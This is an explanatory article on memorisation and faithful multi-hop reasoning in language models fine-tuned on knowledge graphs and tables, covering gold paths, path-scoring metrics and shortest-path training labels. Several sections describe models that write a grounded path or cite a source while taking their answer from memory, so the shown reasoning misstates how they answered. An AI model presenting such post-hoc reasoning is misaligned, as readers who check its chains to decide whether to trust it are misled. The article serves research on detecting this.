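# Memorisation and faithful multi-hop reasoning in language models fine-tuned on knowledge graphs and tables

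## Background: graphs, tables, gold paths and two meanings of faithfulness

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a narrower set of examples. Developers fine-tune language models on knowledge graphs and tables either to put the facts into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to teach the model to write out a chain of facts before it answers. In both cases the model can give the right answer, and even show the right chain, without using the chain to reach the answer. The training data may have contained the same question, or a word in the question may be enough to guess from. Researchers who study memorisation and faithful multi-hop reasoning try to determine whether the answer came from the chain or from one of these other sources. The difference matters to anyone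 who reads the chain to decide whether to trust the answer, because a chain that played no part in producing the answer does not show how the model reached it.

### Triples, hops and gold paths

A knowledge graph is a set of facts in the form of triples. Each triple (h, r, t) links a head entity h to a tail entity t by a named relation r. Real graphs are large: Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, put Freebase, the graph behind many of the older benchmarks, at around 88 million entities and 126 million triples. Four invented triples about a film called Glass Harbour are enough for most of the ideas here:

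- Glass Harbour, *directed by*, Ana Ruiz
- Ana Ruiz, *born in*, Lodz
- Lodz, *located in*, Poland
- Glass Harbour, *produced in*, Poland

No single triple answers the question "In which country was the director of Glass Harbour born?" The answer takes three steps, from the film to Ana Ruiz, from Ana Ruiz to Lodz, and from Lodz to Poland. Each step along one triple is a hop, and a question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question. Ana Ruiz and Lodz are bridge entities because each is the answer to one hop and the starting point of the next. Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Theseus in the Graph*, write a path of n hops as ((e₀, r₁, e₁), (e₁, r₂, e₂), …, (eₙ₋₁, rₙ, eₙ)), where e₀ is the topic entity, where the question starts, and eₙ is the answer. Without the entities, the path reduces to the relation sequence (r₁, …, rₙ), which in this example is *directed by*, *born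 in*, *located in*.

The gold path is the reference path for a question. Researchers seldom write gold paths by hand. Several benchmarks pair each question with a query in SPARQL, a standard language for querying graphs, and the path comes out of the query. For Glass Harbour the query would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT ?country WHERE {
  GlassHarbour  directed_by  ?person .
  ?person       born_in      ?city .
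  ?city         located_in   ?country .
}
```

The names with question marks are blanks that the database fills. SELECT returns only the last one, Poland. Nguyen and colleagues replace SELECT with CONSTRUCT, which returns the matching triples, and then search that small graph for paths from the topic entity to the answer. The query does not include *produced in*, so it does not return the fourth triple, and the search finds only the three-hop path.

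This works less well for some benchmarks than for others. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the two most common ones, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), supply queries rather than ordered paths, while MetaQA, a set of questions about films, has no evidence paths for individual questions. Many questions also start from more than one entity, so their evidence is a small tree with several branches. This is true of about 70% of the test questions in GTSQA, which Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) built from Wikidata in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*. The reference can also be wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports that only 52% of the answers to 100 inspected WebQSP questions, and 49.33% of the answers to 300 from CWQ, were judged correct. Some disagreement between a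 model and a gold path is therefore due to the benchmark.

Where no query exists, the usual substitute is the shortest path from the topic entity to the answer. In the Glass Harbour graph this gives the wrong path, the single triple Glass Harbour, *produced in*, Poland. It ends at the right country, but where a company made a film has no bearing on its director's birthplace.

Real graphs contain many such shortcuts. Cattaneo and colleagues give the question "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The correct path runs through a son and a grandson to "saint", but Gregory was a saint too, so one hop from Gregory reaches the same answer. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about which countries border Spain, where a path through the euro leads to Portugal. The problem grows with the number of hops. For four-hop questions in GTSQA,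 an average of only 13% of the triples on shortest paths belong to the correct evidence, and more than 72% of the correct triples are not on any shortest path.

Knowing the correct answers to a question does not reliably identify its gold path. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, tried to pick out the gold path by checking which candidate leads to exactly the right set of answers. They used samples of 200 training questions, each with several paths to the answer. The method ranked the reference path first for 71.3% of the WebQSP questions but only 22.2% of those from CWQ, which has longer and more complicated questions.

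But some shortcuts are valid. A model can find the country of the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge by going through its municipality, Emmen, or straight to the Netherlands, and Cattaneo and colleagues accept both. The Glass Harbour shortcut is invalid because a Polish film can have a Portuguese director.

### The same question over linked tables

The same kind of question arises with tables that refer to one another. W3C's *A Direct Mapping of Relational Data to RDF* (2012), a web standard, describes how to turn tables into graph triples. Each row becomes a head entity, each column name a relation, and each cell value a tail. A foreign key, a cell that identifies a row in another table, becomes a link between the two rows. In the standard's example, Bob's row in a People table has 18 in its address column, and row 18 of an Addresses table contains "Cambridge" and "MA", so getting from Bob to a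 state takes two hops. Sue's address cell is empty and yields no triple, so no path leads from Sue to any state.

The Glass Harbour example can be stored in three tables, Films, People and Places. In Films, the film's director cell points to Ana Ruiz's row in People. Her birthplace cell points to the Lodz row in Places, where the country cell contains "Poland". The shortcut is in the film's own row, in the "production country" cell next to the title.

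The correspondence does not hold for the many table questions that require counting or comparing, because no path ends at the answer. In a graph example from *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG*, the answer is the number of distilled spirits associated with tequila, which must be found by counting links because no entity in the graph represents it. For such questions, the natural reference is a query or a set of cells.

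### Two uses of fine-tuning

To store the Glass Harbour triples in a model, a developer might turn them into practice questions such as "Who directed Glass Harbour?" and train the model until it answers them with no graph in the prompt. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) try to do this with an open model, Qwen3-14B, and graphs about two diseases, gastroparesis and diabetes. They treat a wrong answer to a one-hop question as missing knowledge and train the model further on new items about it. The model eventually answers all the one-hop validation questions correctly, but only after they remove triples they judged to be noise.

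The other use is to teach the model to write paths. The prompt contains a graph or a table, and the model learns to write a path over it before answering. The facts can differ between prompts, but the skill should carry over. In a common variant, the model is never given the graph. Gao and colleagues train a model with 8 billion parameters to write a relation sequence from the question and its topic entity. A program then follows that sequence through Freebase, and GPT-4o answers from the results. Reasoning on Graphs, an earlier method, works in much the same way. In this variant, the relation names come from the model's weights and the entities come from the graph.

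Some training combines the two uses. After the storage stage, Fonseka and Jha apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs, and they reward both correct answers and agreement with the graph path. It can be hard to tell what a training run has achieved. *Omanic* (2026) examines whether fine-tuning Qwen3-8B added facts or improved its reasoning across hops. The fine-tuned model concentrated its probability on fewer answers than the original did, whether or not it reasoned step by step. This seems to fit either explanation, since a model with more facts in its weights would also favour fewer answers.

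### Three things a model may memorise

A model can memorise a fact, such as (Ana Ruiz, *born in*, Lodz), and reuse it to help answer other questions, including one about film directors from Lodz.

The model can memorise an answer. Training then links the whole question about Glass Harbour directly to "Poland", bypassing Ana Ruiz and Lodz, and the same model may fail when a user asks who directed the film. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes such direct links between the first and last entity of a chain. Benchmarks can reward this memorisation. In the text question-answering datasets that *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) examines, about 30% of test questions overlap with training questions. An untrained word-matching system answered about 20% of the test questions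 correctly by looking up similar training questions. *Facts as Experts* (2020) found that 57.5% of the answers in the test data of WebQSP, a graph benchmark, also occur as answers to training questions. A repeated answer is weaker evidence of memorisation than a repeated question, since "Poland" can be the right answer to many unrelated questions.

Finally, a model can memorise the shape of a path. It may have learned to write *directed by*, *born in*, *located in* whenever "country" and "director" appear together. That path is correct for the original Glass Harbour question, but for "In which country did the director of Glass Harbour die?" it leads to the country of birth. Cattaneo and colleagues designed GTSQA partly to expose this problem. No test answer occurs as a training answer, 37.2% of test questions need a relation absent from the training set, and 47.3% need an arrangement of triples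 absent from it. The systems that predict paths struggled with unfamiliar relations, although one that restricts its output to paths in the graph was less affected.

Memorising facts is not in itself a fault, because a model with no graph in its prompt can reason from Glass Harbour to Poland only if its weights already hold the three facts. Storing the facts does not guarantee that the model can combine them, so *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) scores recall and use separately.

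Memory can help even when the prompt supplies the facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) compares general-purpose models on chains of Wikidata facts, without written reasoning. At six hops, with the facts in the prompt under invented names, Kimi reached 29% accuracy, while DeepSeek and Nemotron fell to chance. With real names, which let the models also use memory, accuracy was between 36% and 71%. Some of that gain may come from lucky guesses based on familiar names, which accuracy alone cannot rule out. Memory becomes a problem when a model displays a path over the supplied graph but takes its answer from its weights, because correcting the graph then doesn't correct the answer.

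### Two meanings of "faithful"

In much of the work on knowledge graphs, a faithful path is one that the graph supports. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, call a chain faithful if it forms a path in the graph from the question to the answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) scores faithfulness by whether an answer comes fully, partly or not at all from exploration of the graph. Other researchers use the word to make a causal claim. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) calls a model faithful to an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a query, if relevant changes to that structure produce corresponding changes in the final decision. It is clearer to call a path *grounded* when the graph or table supports every step, and an answer *causally faithful* when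 it depends on the path.

Either property can hold without the other. Suppose a model writes the gold path for Glass Harbour, word for word, and answers "Poland". The path is grounded. Now an experimenter changes the middle of the written path so that Ana Ruiz comes from Porto, and Porto is in Portugal, and lets the model answer again. If it still answers "Poland", the answer did not depend on the path. It came by a bypass, perhaps from *produced in* or from a memorised answer. (A change from Lodz to Krakow would have shown nothing, since Krakow is in Poland as well.)

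In the opposite case, the model misreads the graph and writes that Ana Ruiz was born in Seville and Seville is in Spain. It answers "Spain", but when the experimenter replaces Seville and Spain in the path with Porto and Portugal, it answers "Portugal". The answer "Spain" is therefore causally faithful to a path that is not grounded in the graph.

Researchers do not agree on what to call that second model. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study citations of text documents and require that the cited document both support the statement and have causally affected it. The Seville answer is unfaithful by that standard but faithful by the standard of Somov and colleagues, because they test whether a model follows a structure even after they have put an error into it.

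A grounded path can be irrelevant to the question, as the one-hop path through *produced in* is. A true path can also fail the grounding test because the graph is incomplete. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) calls a supporting path "evidence support, not a certificate of truth", and treats the lack of one as missing support rather than proof of falsity.

Some of the plainest evidence on how often claims are grounded in a source but don't depend on it comes from text retrieval, using models with no special training on graphs or tables. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, meaning that the model answered from memory and then attached a document that agreed. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked again. Across six models, between 1.2%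 and 15.7% of testable claims still contained the original value, which must have come from memory. The rate depends on how far the false value is from the true one, so it is not a fixed property of a model. An automatic check of whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory, which matters more for the choice of test than the rate does.

*ProvenAI* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations. The last score matters most where one model writes both the path and the answer. In Liu and colleagues' system, a program follows the relation sequence through the graph and returns the entities at the end, so the answer depends on the path unless the search fails and the system falls back on the model's memory.

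## How a predicted path is scored against the gold path

A path score measures how closely a model's predicted path matches the gold path. In *Theseus in the Graph*, Hernandez and colleagues define four such scores and report them alongside answer accuracy. In the formulas below, P is the predicted path, G is the gold path, E(P) is the set of triples in P, and R(P) is the sequence of relations in P. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

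```
Path edit distance      = Lev(P, G)
Relation edit distance  = Lev(R(P), R(G))

Edge precision   = |E(P) ∩ E(G)| / |E(P)|
Edge recall      = |E(P) ∩ E(G)| / |E(G)|
Edge-overlap F1  = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Relation-overlap F1 uses the same formulas, with sets of relation names instead of sets of triples. Both F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An edit distance of 0 means an exact match, and the worst possible value is the length of the longer path.

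The system under test proposes 100 paths per question, each with a probability. Its first answer is the endpoint of the most probable path. Hits@1 measures answer accuracy as the share of questions for which this first answer is correct. The four path scores evaluate the same path.

### One question, four paths

Suppose a model writes that Ana Ruiz directed Glass Harbour, that she was born in Krakow, and that Krakow is in Poland. The table compares this path with three others a model might write before answering "Poland".

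| Path the model writes | Path edit distance | Relation edit distance | Edge F1 | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gold path | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krakow in place of Lodz | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| The gold triples, with the first one moved to the end | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Glass Harbour, *produced in*, Poland | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Krakow is a single mistake, but it makes two triples wrong because the birthplace is a bridge entity, so the path edit distance is 2. Only one triple in three is correct, so edge precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. The relation scores are perfect because they ignore entities. In the third row, every fact is right and only the order is wrong. Its path edit distance is also 2, but its edge F1 differs from that of the Krakow path.

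A memorised path shape can also score well on the relation metrics when the answer is wrong. Suppose the question asks where the director died, and Ana Ruiz died in Lisbon. A model that writes the familiar birthplace path gets the answer wrong, but its relation edit distance is only 1 and its relation F1 is 2/3. Relation F1 also compares sets, so it counts a repeated relation only once. If a question asks for someone's father's father and the model stops at the father, relation F1 is still 1.

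A model could get the perfect scores in the top row without using the path to reach its answer. Suppose one model works out "Poland" from Lodz, while another has memorised both the answer and the chain that accompanied it in training. Both models produce the same text, and all five scores depend only on the path and the answer, so both get the same scores. A better formula for comparing paths would not distinguish them either. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as editing the written path.

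When Hernandez and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models the gold path along with the question, the models answered between 90.9% and 99.7% of single-answer questions correctly. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a benchmark with gold paths of up to six hops, uses the same set-up to estimate the highest accuracy its questions allow. High accuracy in this set-up shows that the path is enough to answer from, but not that the models needed it. The facts in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment come from Wikidata, so the models may have known many of them already.

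The opposite case also occurs. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, define gold path coverage as the share of questions for which the retrieved part of the graph contains the whole gold path. In a trial on multi-hop questions, they found that a capable model could still answer correctly from memory when retrieval had missed the evidence. They therefore recommend scoring retrieval before looking at the answer. (Coverage needs a precision score beside it, because a system that retrieved the entire graph would have perfect coverage.)

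### Two reference points

In *Theseus*, the answer is the place where the path ends, so the agent can't answer without producing a path. But it could still learn to reach likely answers by any route, ignoring the steps in the question. The path scores can help to detect this if there is a baseline to compare them with.

Hernandez and colleagues provide two baselines that don't use the question. The first, a random walker, picks an outgoing triple at random at each step, and its score is averaged over 100 walks per question. The second, a searcher, knows the correct answers and takes a shortest path to one of them. An agent that scores close to the random walker is getting little guidance from the question. An agent that beats the searcher matches the gold path more closely than it would by knowing the answers and taking a shortest path. The searcher's score is neither an upper nor a lower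 bound, because the gold path may not be the shortest.

Answer accuracy also needs a baseline. A random walker ends at a correct answer 58.3% of the time on PathQuestion-Large, an older benchmark with a small graph. The rate is far lower on the two datasets in *Theseus*. KINSHIP has 24 people in two families, 112 triples, and test questions of two or three hops, and the random walker succeeds 9.1% of the time. MQuAKE-ST has about 724,000 triples from Wikidata and test questions of two to four hops, and the walker succeeds 0.6% of the time on its single-answer version.

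The three path-finding agents in *Theseus* have between 4 and 10 million trainable parameters and are not language models, though a frozen language encoder converts the question into numbers for them. MINERVA and MultiHopKG learn by reinforcement learning, while SQUIRE learns to reproduce the gold paths. *The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests eight small language models on the same datasets without fine-tuning them. At each step, a program lists outgoing triples, and the model picks one and decides whether to stop. The prompt includes one solved example. The table shows the three agents, five of the language models and the two reference points, and uses the single-answer version of MQuAKE-ST.

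| System | KINSHIP: Hits@1 | Path edit distance | Edge F1 | MQuAKE-ST: Hits@1 | Path edit distance | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | – | 2.55 | 0.13 | – | 3.38 | 0.03 |
| Searcher that knows the answer | – | 2.10 | 0.22 | – | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| MINERVA | 94.1% | 2.17 | 0.28 | 88.0% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| MultiHopKG | 91.8% | 2.42 | 0.16 | 72.2% | 2.95 | 0.20 |
| SQUIRE | 40.9% | 1.69 | 0.39 | 60.4% | 1.32 | 0.46 |
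| Ministral 3 8B | 94.1% | 0.21 | 0.94 | 89.4% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.1% | 0.16 | 0.96 | 72.8% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 0.45 | 0.86 | 82.4% | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 35.1% | 2.23 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 34.7% | 1.45 | 0.53 | 29.7% | 1.52 | 0.51 |

On KINSHIP, MINERVA and Ministral have the same accuracy but very different paths. MINERVA's path edit distance is slightly worse than the searcher's, while Ministral's is close to zero. This is probably partly because many equivalent routes connect the same relatives. The gold path for "Who is the son of the husband of Penelope?" goes through Christopher, but an agent may be able to go straight to Penelope's son. KINSHIP questions also state the relations one by one, so a language model can easily read off the intended route.

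SQUIRE shows the reverse pattern on KINSHIP, where its paths are the best of the three trained agents and its answers are by far the worst. On MQuAKE-ST, it has a lower relation edit distance than MINERVA (0.45 against 0.59) but a higher path edit distance. It tends to choose the right relations but pass through entities that are not on the gold path, much as in the Krakow example.

MINERVA's accuracy on KINSHIP falls from 94.1% to 20.4% when the questions are paraphrased. Its path edit distance rises to 2.50, nearly that of the random walker, so its choice of path seems to depend on the original wording. The KINSHIP training questions all follow one template. On MQuAKE-ST, where the training questions use more varied templates, paraphrasing only lowers accuracy from 88.0% to 86.1%.

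The table also shows that path edit distance unfairly favours short paths. Gold paths on MQuAKE-ST average about 2.5 triples, so a model that wrote no path at all would score about 2.5 and beat both the random walker and MultiHopKG. Phi-4 Mini answers fewer than a third of the questions correctly, yet it beats even the searcher on this metric. It makes 1.75 choices per question on average, which suggests that it often stops too early. Llama 3.1 uses almost all of the four steps allowed, so it probably continues past the answer on many questions that need fewer steps. Phi-4 Mini looks clearly better than Llama by path edit distance, but edge F1 puts Llama slightly ahead.

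Changing only the prompt can also affect accuracy and path quality differently. Adding the solved example raised Llama's accuracy on MQuAKE-ST from 25.7% to 35.1%, but its path edit distance got slightly worse. Both measures improved greatly for Gemma on KINSHIP. Granite 3.3, another of the eight models, became less accurate on both datasets.

So far the endpoint of the path has counted as the answer. *The Path Matters* also tests three of the models on MQuAKE-ST with a search in the style of Think-on-Graph, where the model prunes candidate paths and then writes an answer in its own words. With one path kept at a time, Ministral's path ended at the right answer for 30.3% of questions, but its written answer was right for 48.3%. It therefore answered at least 18% of questions correctly although the path ended somewhere else. The model may have recalled these answers from memory, but they may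 also have appeared earlier on the path or in other evidence the search had gathered, so the difference does not directly measure bypass.

### Chains written as ordinary sentences

A model that reasons in prose does not write triples, so its sentences have to be converted into triples before they can be scored. Nguyen and colleagues built a method for this in 2024 and applied it to models ranging from Mistral 7B to Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), none of which had been trained specifically on graphs. The prompt included five worked examples but no graph for the question, so the models had to recall the facts from memory.

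The method uses an encoder to turn each written step and each triple into a vector, and picks the ten triples whose vectors are most similar to the step. It then scores each of them:

```
score = (vector similarity + head match + tail match) / 3
```

The two match terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the names of the triple's entities match words in the step. The triple with the highest score represents the step. For example, "Corfu is an island located in Greece" becomes a triple that links Corfu to Greece. Nguyen and colleagues call a chain faithful, meaning grounded, if every chosen triple scores at least 0.7, each triple starts where the previous one ended, and the final answer is right. The method's labels agreed well with those of two doctoral students on 100 of ChatGPT's chains, with an F1 of 89.3 for faithful chains and 90.8 for unfaithful ones.

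The models' F1 was higher for answers than for chains, by an average of 15.76 points on ComplexWebQuestions and 16.44 on GrailQA, another benchmark built on Freebase. Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may know more of the answers without having to reason.

The evidence for that growth is mixed. On GrailQA, the gap rises from 11.7 and 14.2 points for the two models with 7 billion parameters to 19.5 for ChatGPT. On ComplexWebQuestions, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT have similar gaps, 11.3 and 12.7, and the mid-sized Vicuna 33B has by far the largest, 28.6. Even the GrailQA trend may not mean much, because no model's chain score there exceeds 4.2. The gap is therefore almost equal to the answer score and has to grow as models answer more questions correctly. Dividing the chain score by the answer score instead gives ChatGPT the highest ratio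 of the six models on both benchmarks, about 18% on GrailQA and 74% on ComplexWebQuestions.

Some failed chains are also better than the verdict suggests. For a question about the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was used, the model writes two true sentences about the cruzado and Brazil and answers "Brazilian real". The chain fails because it never states the last hop as a step. In another case, the model writes that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The gold triple has Easton, which is a town in Connecticut, but the match scores only 0.57 and counts as a factual error.

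To keep the graph used for checking small, Nguyen and colleagues built it from the gold evidence for their questions instead of using all of Freebase, so a true step on a different route may also have no triple to match. The human check can't show how often this happens, because the students also judged the chains against the gold paths.

### When several paths are valid

Suppose Glass Harbour has a second director, Marek Nowak, who was born in Gdansk. A path through Nowak, Gdansk and Poland is as good as the one through Ana Ruiz, but the two paths share no triples. The Nowak path therefore has a path edit distance of 3 and an edge F1 of 0, the same scores as the invalid shortcut through *produced in*.

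The usual reply is to collect all the valid paths and score the prediction against whichever fits best:

```
Path edit distance = the smallest Lev(P, G) over all valid gold paths G
Edge-overlap F1    = the largest F1(P, G) over all valid gold paths G
```

The Nowak path then correctly scores 0 and 1. For questions with several answers, Hernandez and colleagues count every path that follows the gold relation sequence through the graph as valid. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) tests how a similar change affects scores on PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large. It keeps the agents' paths fixed and replaces the published gold paths with all paths in the graph that follow the same relations. Every agent's path scores improve, but the gain is smaller on PathQuestion-Large, especially for MINERVA, so alternative entities explain only part of the disagreement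 with the published gold paths there.

Even with this remedy, only one relation sequence counts as correct. If the gold path from Nieuw-Weerdinge to the Netherlands goes through Emmen, a model that takes the valid direct link gets a path edit distance of 2, however many entities the references allow. Accepting other relation sequences means deciding which ones answer the question. In an example that Gao and colleagues take from ComplexWebQuestions, several candidate paths reach plausible answers, but the one that matches the benchmark's query goes from a newspaper to the region where it circulates, then to the languages spoken there.

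*Clearing the FoG* (2026) uses a language model to make that decision. A search lists the paths from the question's entities to the answers, and the language model accepts those that meet every condition in the question. For a question about who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999, it rejects a path that only connects people to the office. The triples from all accepted paths form the gold evidence. This suits a system that retrieves the evidence, but it is less suitable for scoring a single written path. If two valid paths have equal length and share no triples, a model that writes one of them perfectly has a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3.

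Experts can judge an unexpected path directly. *AdaPath* (2026) points out that exact matching can't show whether a path that differs from the reference still makes biological sense. Nine biomedical experts therefore rated the reasoning of several systems on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced it. The ratings covered only ten questions, and expert rating would be hard to extend to a full benchmark. The ratings also don't test causal faithfulness.

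All of these remedies can change a system's score even when the system stays the same, so path scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same references.

### Path F1 and what a low score means

Park, Kim and Choi (2026), in *SPARK*, fine-tune a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on questions generated from a graph of scientific papers. The nodes of the graph include passages, figures, tables and claims. Their Path F1 compares K, the pairs of neighbouring nodes on the gold path, with M, the pairs of nodes that the model refers to:

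```
Path F1 = 2 × |M ∩ K| / (|M| + |K|)
```

Path F1 resembles edge-overlap F1 without the relation labels. For the Krakow path, both scores are 1/3. But if a model writes that Ana Ruiz *died* in Lodz, Path F1 is 1 because every pair of nodes is correct, while edge F1 drops to 2/3.

Park and colleagues interpret high accuracy with low Path F1 as a sign that the model has bypassed the intended path, "indicating an absence of genuine multi-hop relational reasoning". A model with a memorised answer could produce this pattern, but a model that reasons along a valid path through Marek Nowak would also score 0, because the formula compares its path with a single gold path. A model that answers only "Poland" would score 0 too, even if it had worked through Ana Ruiz and Lodz internally, because the formula scores only what the model writes.

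The model answers without access to the graph, so it has no information about which passages or claims count as nodes, or what they are called. Someone must therefore extract a path from the answer by deciding which pairs of nodes its prose refers to, and Park and colleagues give no method for doing so. Errors in this step could also produce a low score. A low score is evidence that the model did not reason only if other valid paths, unstated steps and extraction errors have all been ruled out.

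The paper's own results are similarly ambiguous. Path F1 is 0.41 when training rewards only correct answers, and 0.63 when it also rewards links that exist in the graph and consistency with the graph's facts. Accuracy on two-hop questions also rises, from 38.4% to 44.8%, although the paper's main results list 61.24% for the full system on two-hop questions, and the paper does not explain the difference. The model may have learned to reason through the intermediate nodes, or just to mention them more often while reaching its answers by other means.

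## What training on gold paths teaches a model

Supervised fine-tuning on gold paths gives the model a question, often with a graph or table, and trains it to reproduce a reference text: the path, then the answer. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the sum of two terms:

```
loss = − log P(path | question, graph)            (path term)
       − log P(answer | question, graph, path)    (answer term)
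```

The path term falls as the gold path becomes more probable, and the answer term falls as the right answer becomes more probable after that path. Neither term depends on how the model computes these probabilities, so any computation that makes "Poland" more probable after the Glass Harbour path will lower the answer term.

### Two models with the same loss

Information theory writes H(answer | question, graph) for the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and graph are given. It is zero if they settle the answer completely. The average answer term cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains once the path is given too, and extra information never raises this minimum:

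```
0 ≤ H(answer | question, graph, path) ≤ H(answer | question, graph)
```

If the question alone determines the answer in the training data, as it does when each question appears with one reference answer, the uncertainty about the answer is zero with or without the path. A model that ignores the path can then reach the same minimum loss as one that reads it, although the path can make the answer easier to compute.

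Training doesn't always produce a bypass, because it tends to lead to easy computations, and one of the easiest is to copy the last entity of the path. The answer then depends on the path, but only on its last entity, so the model could still answer "Poland" without the two earlier triples.

Two hypothetical models are fine-tuned on questions about the country where a film's director was born. In the training data, every film was produced in its director's country of birth, and the same is true of the 100 test questions. Model A writes a path and derives its answer from it. Model B also writes the path, but takes its answer from the *produced in* triple. An experimenter then edits each written path so that the director was born in a different country, and asks for the answer again.

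| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the gold path (100 ordinary questions) | 96 | 96 |
| Answers correctly (same questions) | 95 | 95 |
| Gives the new answer after the edit | 92 | 3 |

The first two rows would look the same with 10,000 questions, as long as the coincidence held in all of them. A model that copies the last entity would do as well as Model A on all three rows. To detect copying, the experimenter could end the edited path at Porto, so that the model has to supply Portugal.

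### Reasoning on Graphs, step by step

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early system for path training. It fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on the training questions of WebQSP and CWQ, both to plan and to answer.

The training labels come from a search. For each question, the benchmark supplies the question entities and the answer entities, and a program finds the shortest paths between them in Freebase and keeps their relation sequences. If Z* is the set of these sequences for a question, the two losses are:

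```
planning loss  = − (1 / |Z*|) × Σ log P(z | question),   summed over every z in Z*
answering loss = − log P(answer | question, paths that follow sequences from Z*)
```

The planner's only input is the question, so it has to learn the names of Freebase's relations and which wording goes with each. All the shortest relation sequences count equally, so when a question has four of them, the planner is trained to give each a probability of one quarter.

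The answering stage learns to pick answers out of retrieved paths. For a new question, the planner generates its three most probable relation sequences, and a program follows them through Freebase. The model then reads all the paths as text and writes an answer with an explanation. This stage is needed because many of the paths end at wrong answers. When Luo and colleagues counted every endpoint as an answer, recall on CWQ was 67.89% but precision was only 18.88%.

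They also varied the paths that the answering stage received:

| Paths supplied to the answering stage | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paths from the planner | 70.81 | 56.17 |
| None | 49.69 | 33.76 |
| Paths retrieved at random | 35.24 | 37.64 |

On WebQSP, random paths lower F1 by more than 14 points compared with no paths, so the answers depend at least partly on the supplied text. But the model also does fairly well with no paths, so it must have another source of answers, either its original training or the fine-tuning questions. Luo and colleagues conclude that random paths are worse than none, but on CWQ random paths are slightly better, perhaps because even a random path from the right entity can contain something useful. The experiment doesn't show how often the model uses its memory when it has good paths, because no condition supplies a path that implies a known answer different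 from the original one.

One of their examples suggests that it sometimes does. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The program retrieves two paths that both go from the World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then along the relation for a team's stadium. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model answers "Busch Stadium", which is the reference answer, and cites the first path as its reason. But the paths differ only in their last entity, so nothing in them favours Busch Stadium, and the model must have chosen it from memory or by luck.

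The planner learns something useful. When Luo and colleagues gave its retrieved paths to ChatGPT, which had no training on them, Hits@1 on WebQSP rose from 66.77% to 81.51%.

### Paths that are right by accident

A shortest-path search would label the Glass Harbour director question with the shortcut *produced in*, and the planning loss would reward the model for writing it. The labels would exclude the three-hop gold path because it is longer.

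Accidental paths cause more trouble when they recur across questions than when they differ, because differing paths mostly cancel out over a large training set. Suppose 1,000 training questions ask which country a film's director was born in, and in 700 cases the film was produced in that same country. The search labels those 700 with *produced in* and the other 300 with the three-hop path. The planner can't tell the two groups apart, because its only input is the question and both groups are worded the same way. It therefore learns to give *produced in* a probability of about 0.7 and ranks it first for every new film. On test questions with the same mixture, that path leads to the right country 70% of the time.

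Writing three sequences instead of one would probably recover the gold path as well, but the answering stage would have to choose between them. That stage was trained on paths from the same search, and in many of them *produced in* led to the right answer.

The same kind of label can enter training through a teacher model. *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025) takes questions from CWQ and finds the shortest Wikidata paths between the question entities and the gold answers. The authors give these paths to two large reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and keep about 3,900 of the resulting reasoning chains, all with correct final answers. They fine-tune smaller models on these chains, a method they call fs1. They argue that shorter paths are more likely to express a meaningful relationship. That is doubtful for longer questions, given how little of the correct evidence Cattaneo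 and colleagues found on shortest paths. Keeping only chains with correct answers doesn't filter out accidental paths, because these also end at the correct answer.

The teacher models also see the gold answer, since every path ends there. A chain written to reach a known answer may not show how anyone could have found it. Even so, fine-tuning on these chains raised Qwen2.5-32B's chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 attempts, with no graph in the prompt, by 6 to 14 percentage points across six benchmarks. This could reflect better reasoning, easier recall of facts or more varied guesses. Zhang and colleagues report larger gains on questions with three or more hops. However, they assumed that any question without listed Wikidata relations needed more than three hops, so that group may contain some easy questions.

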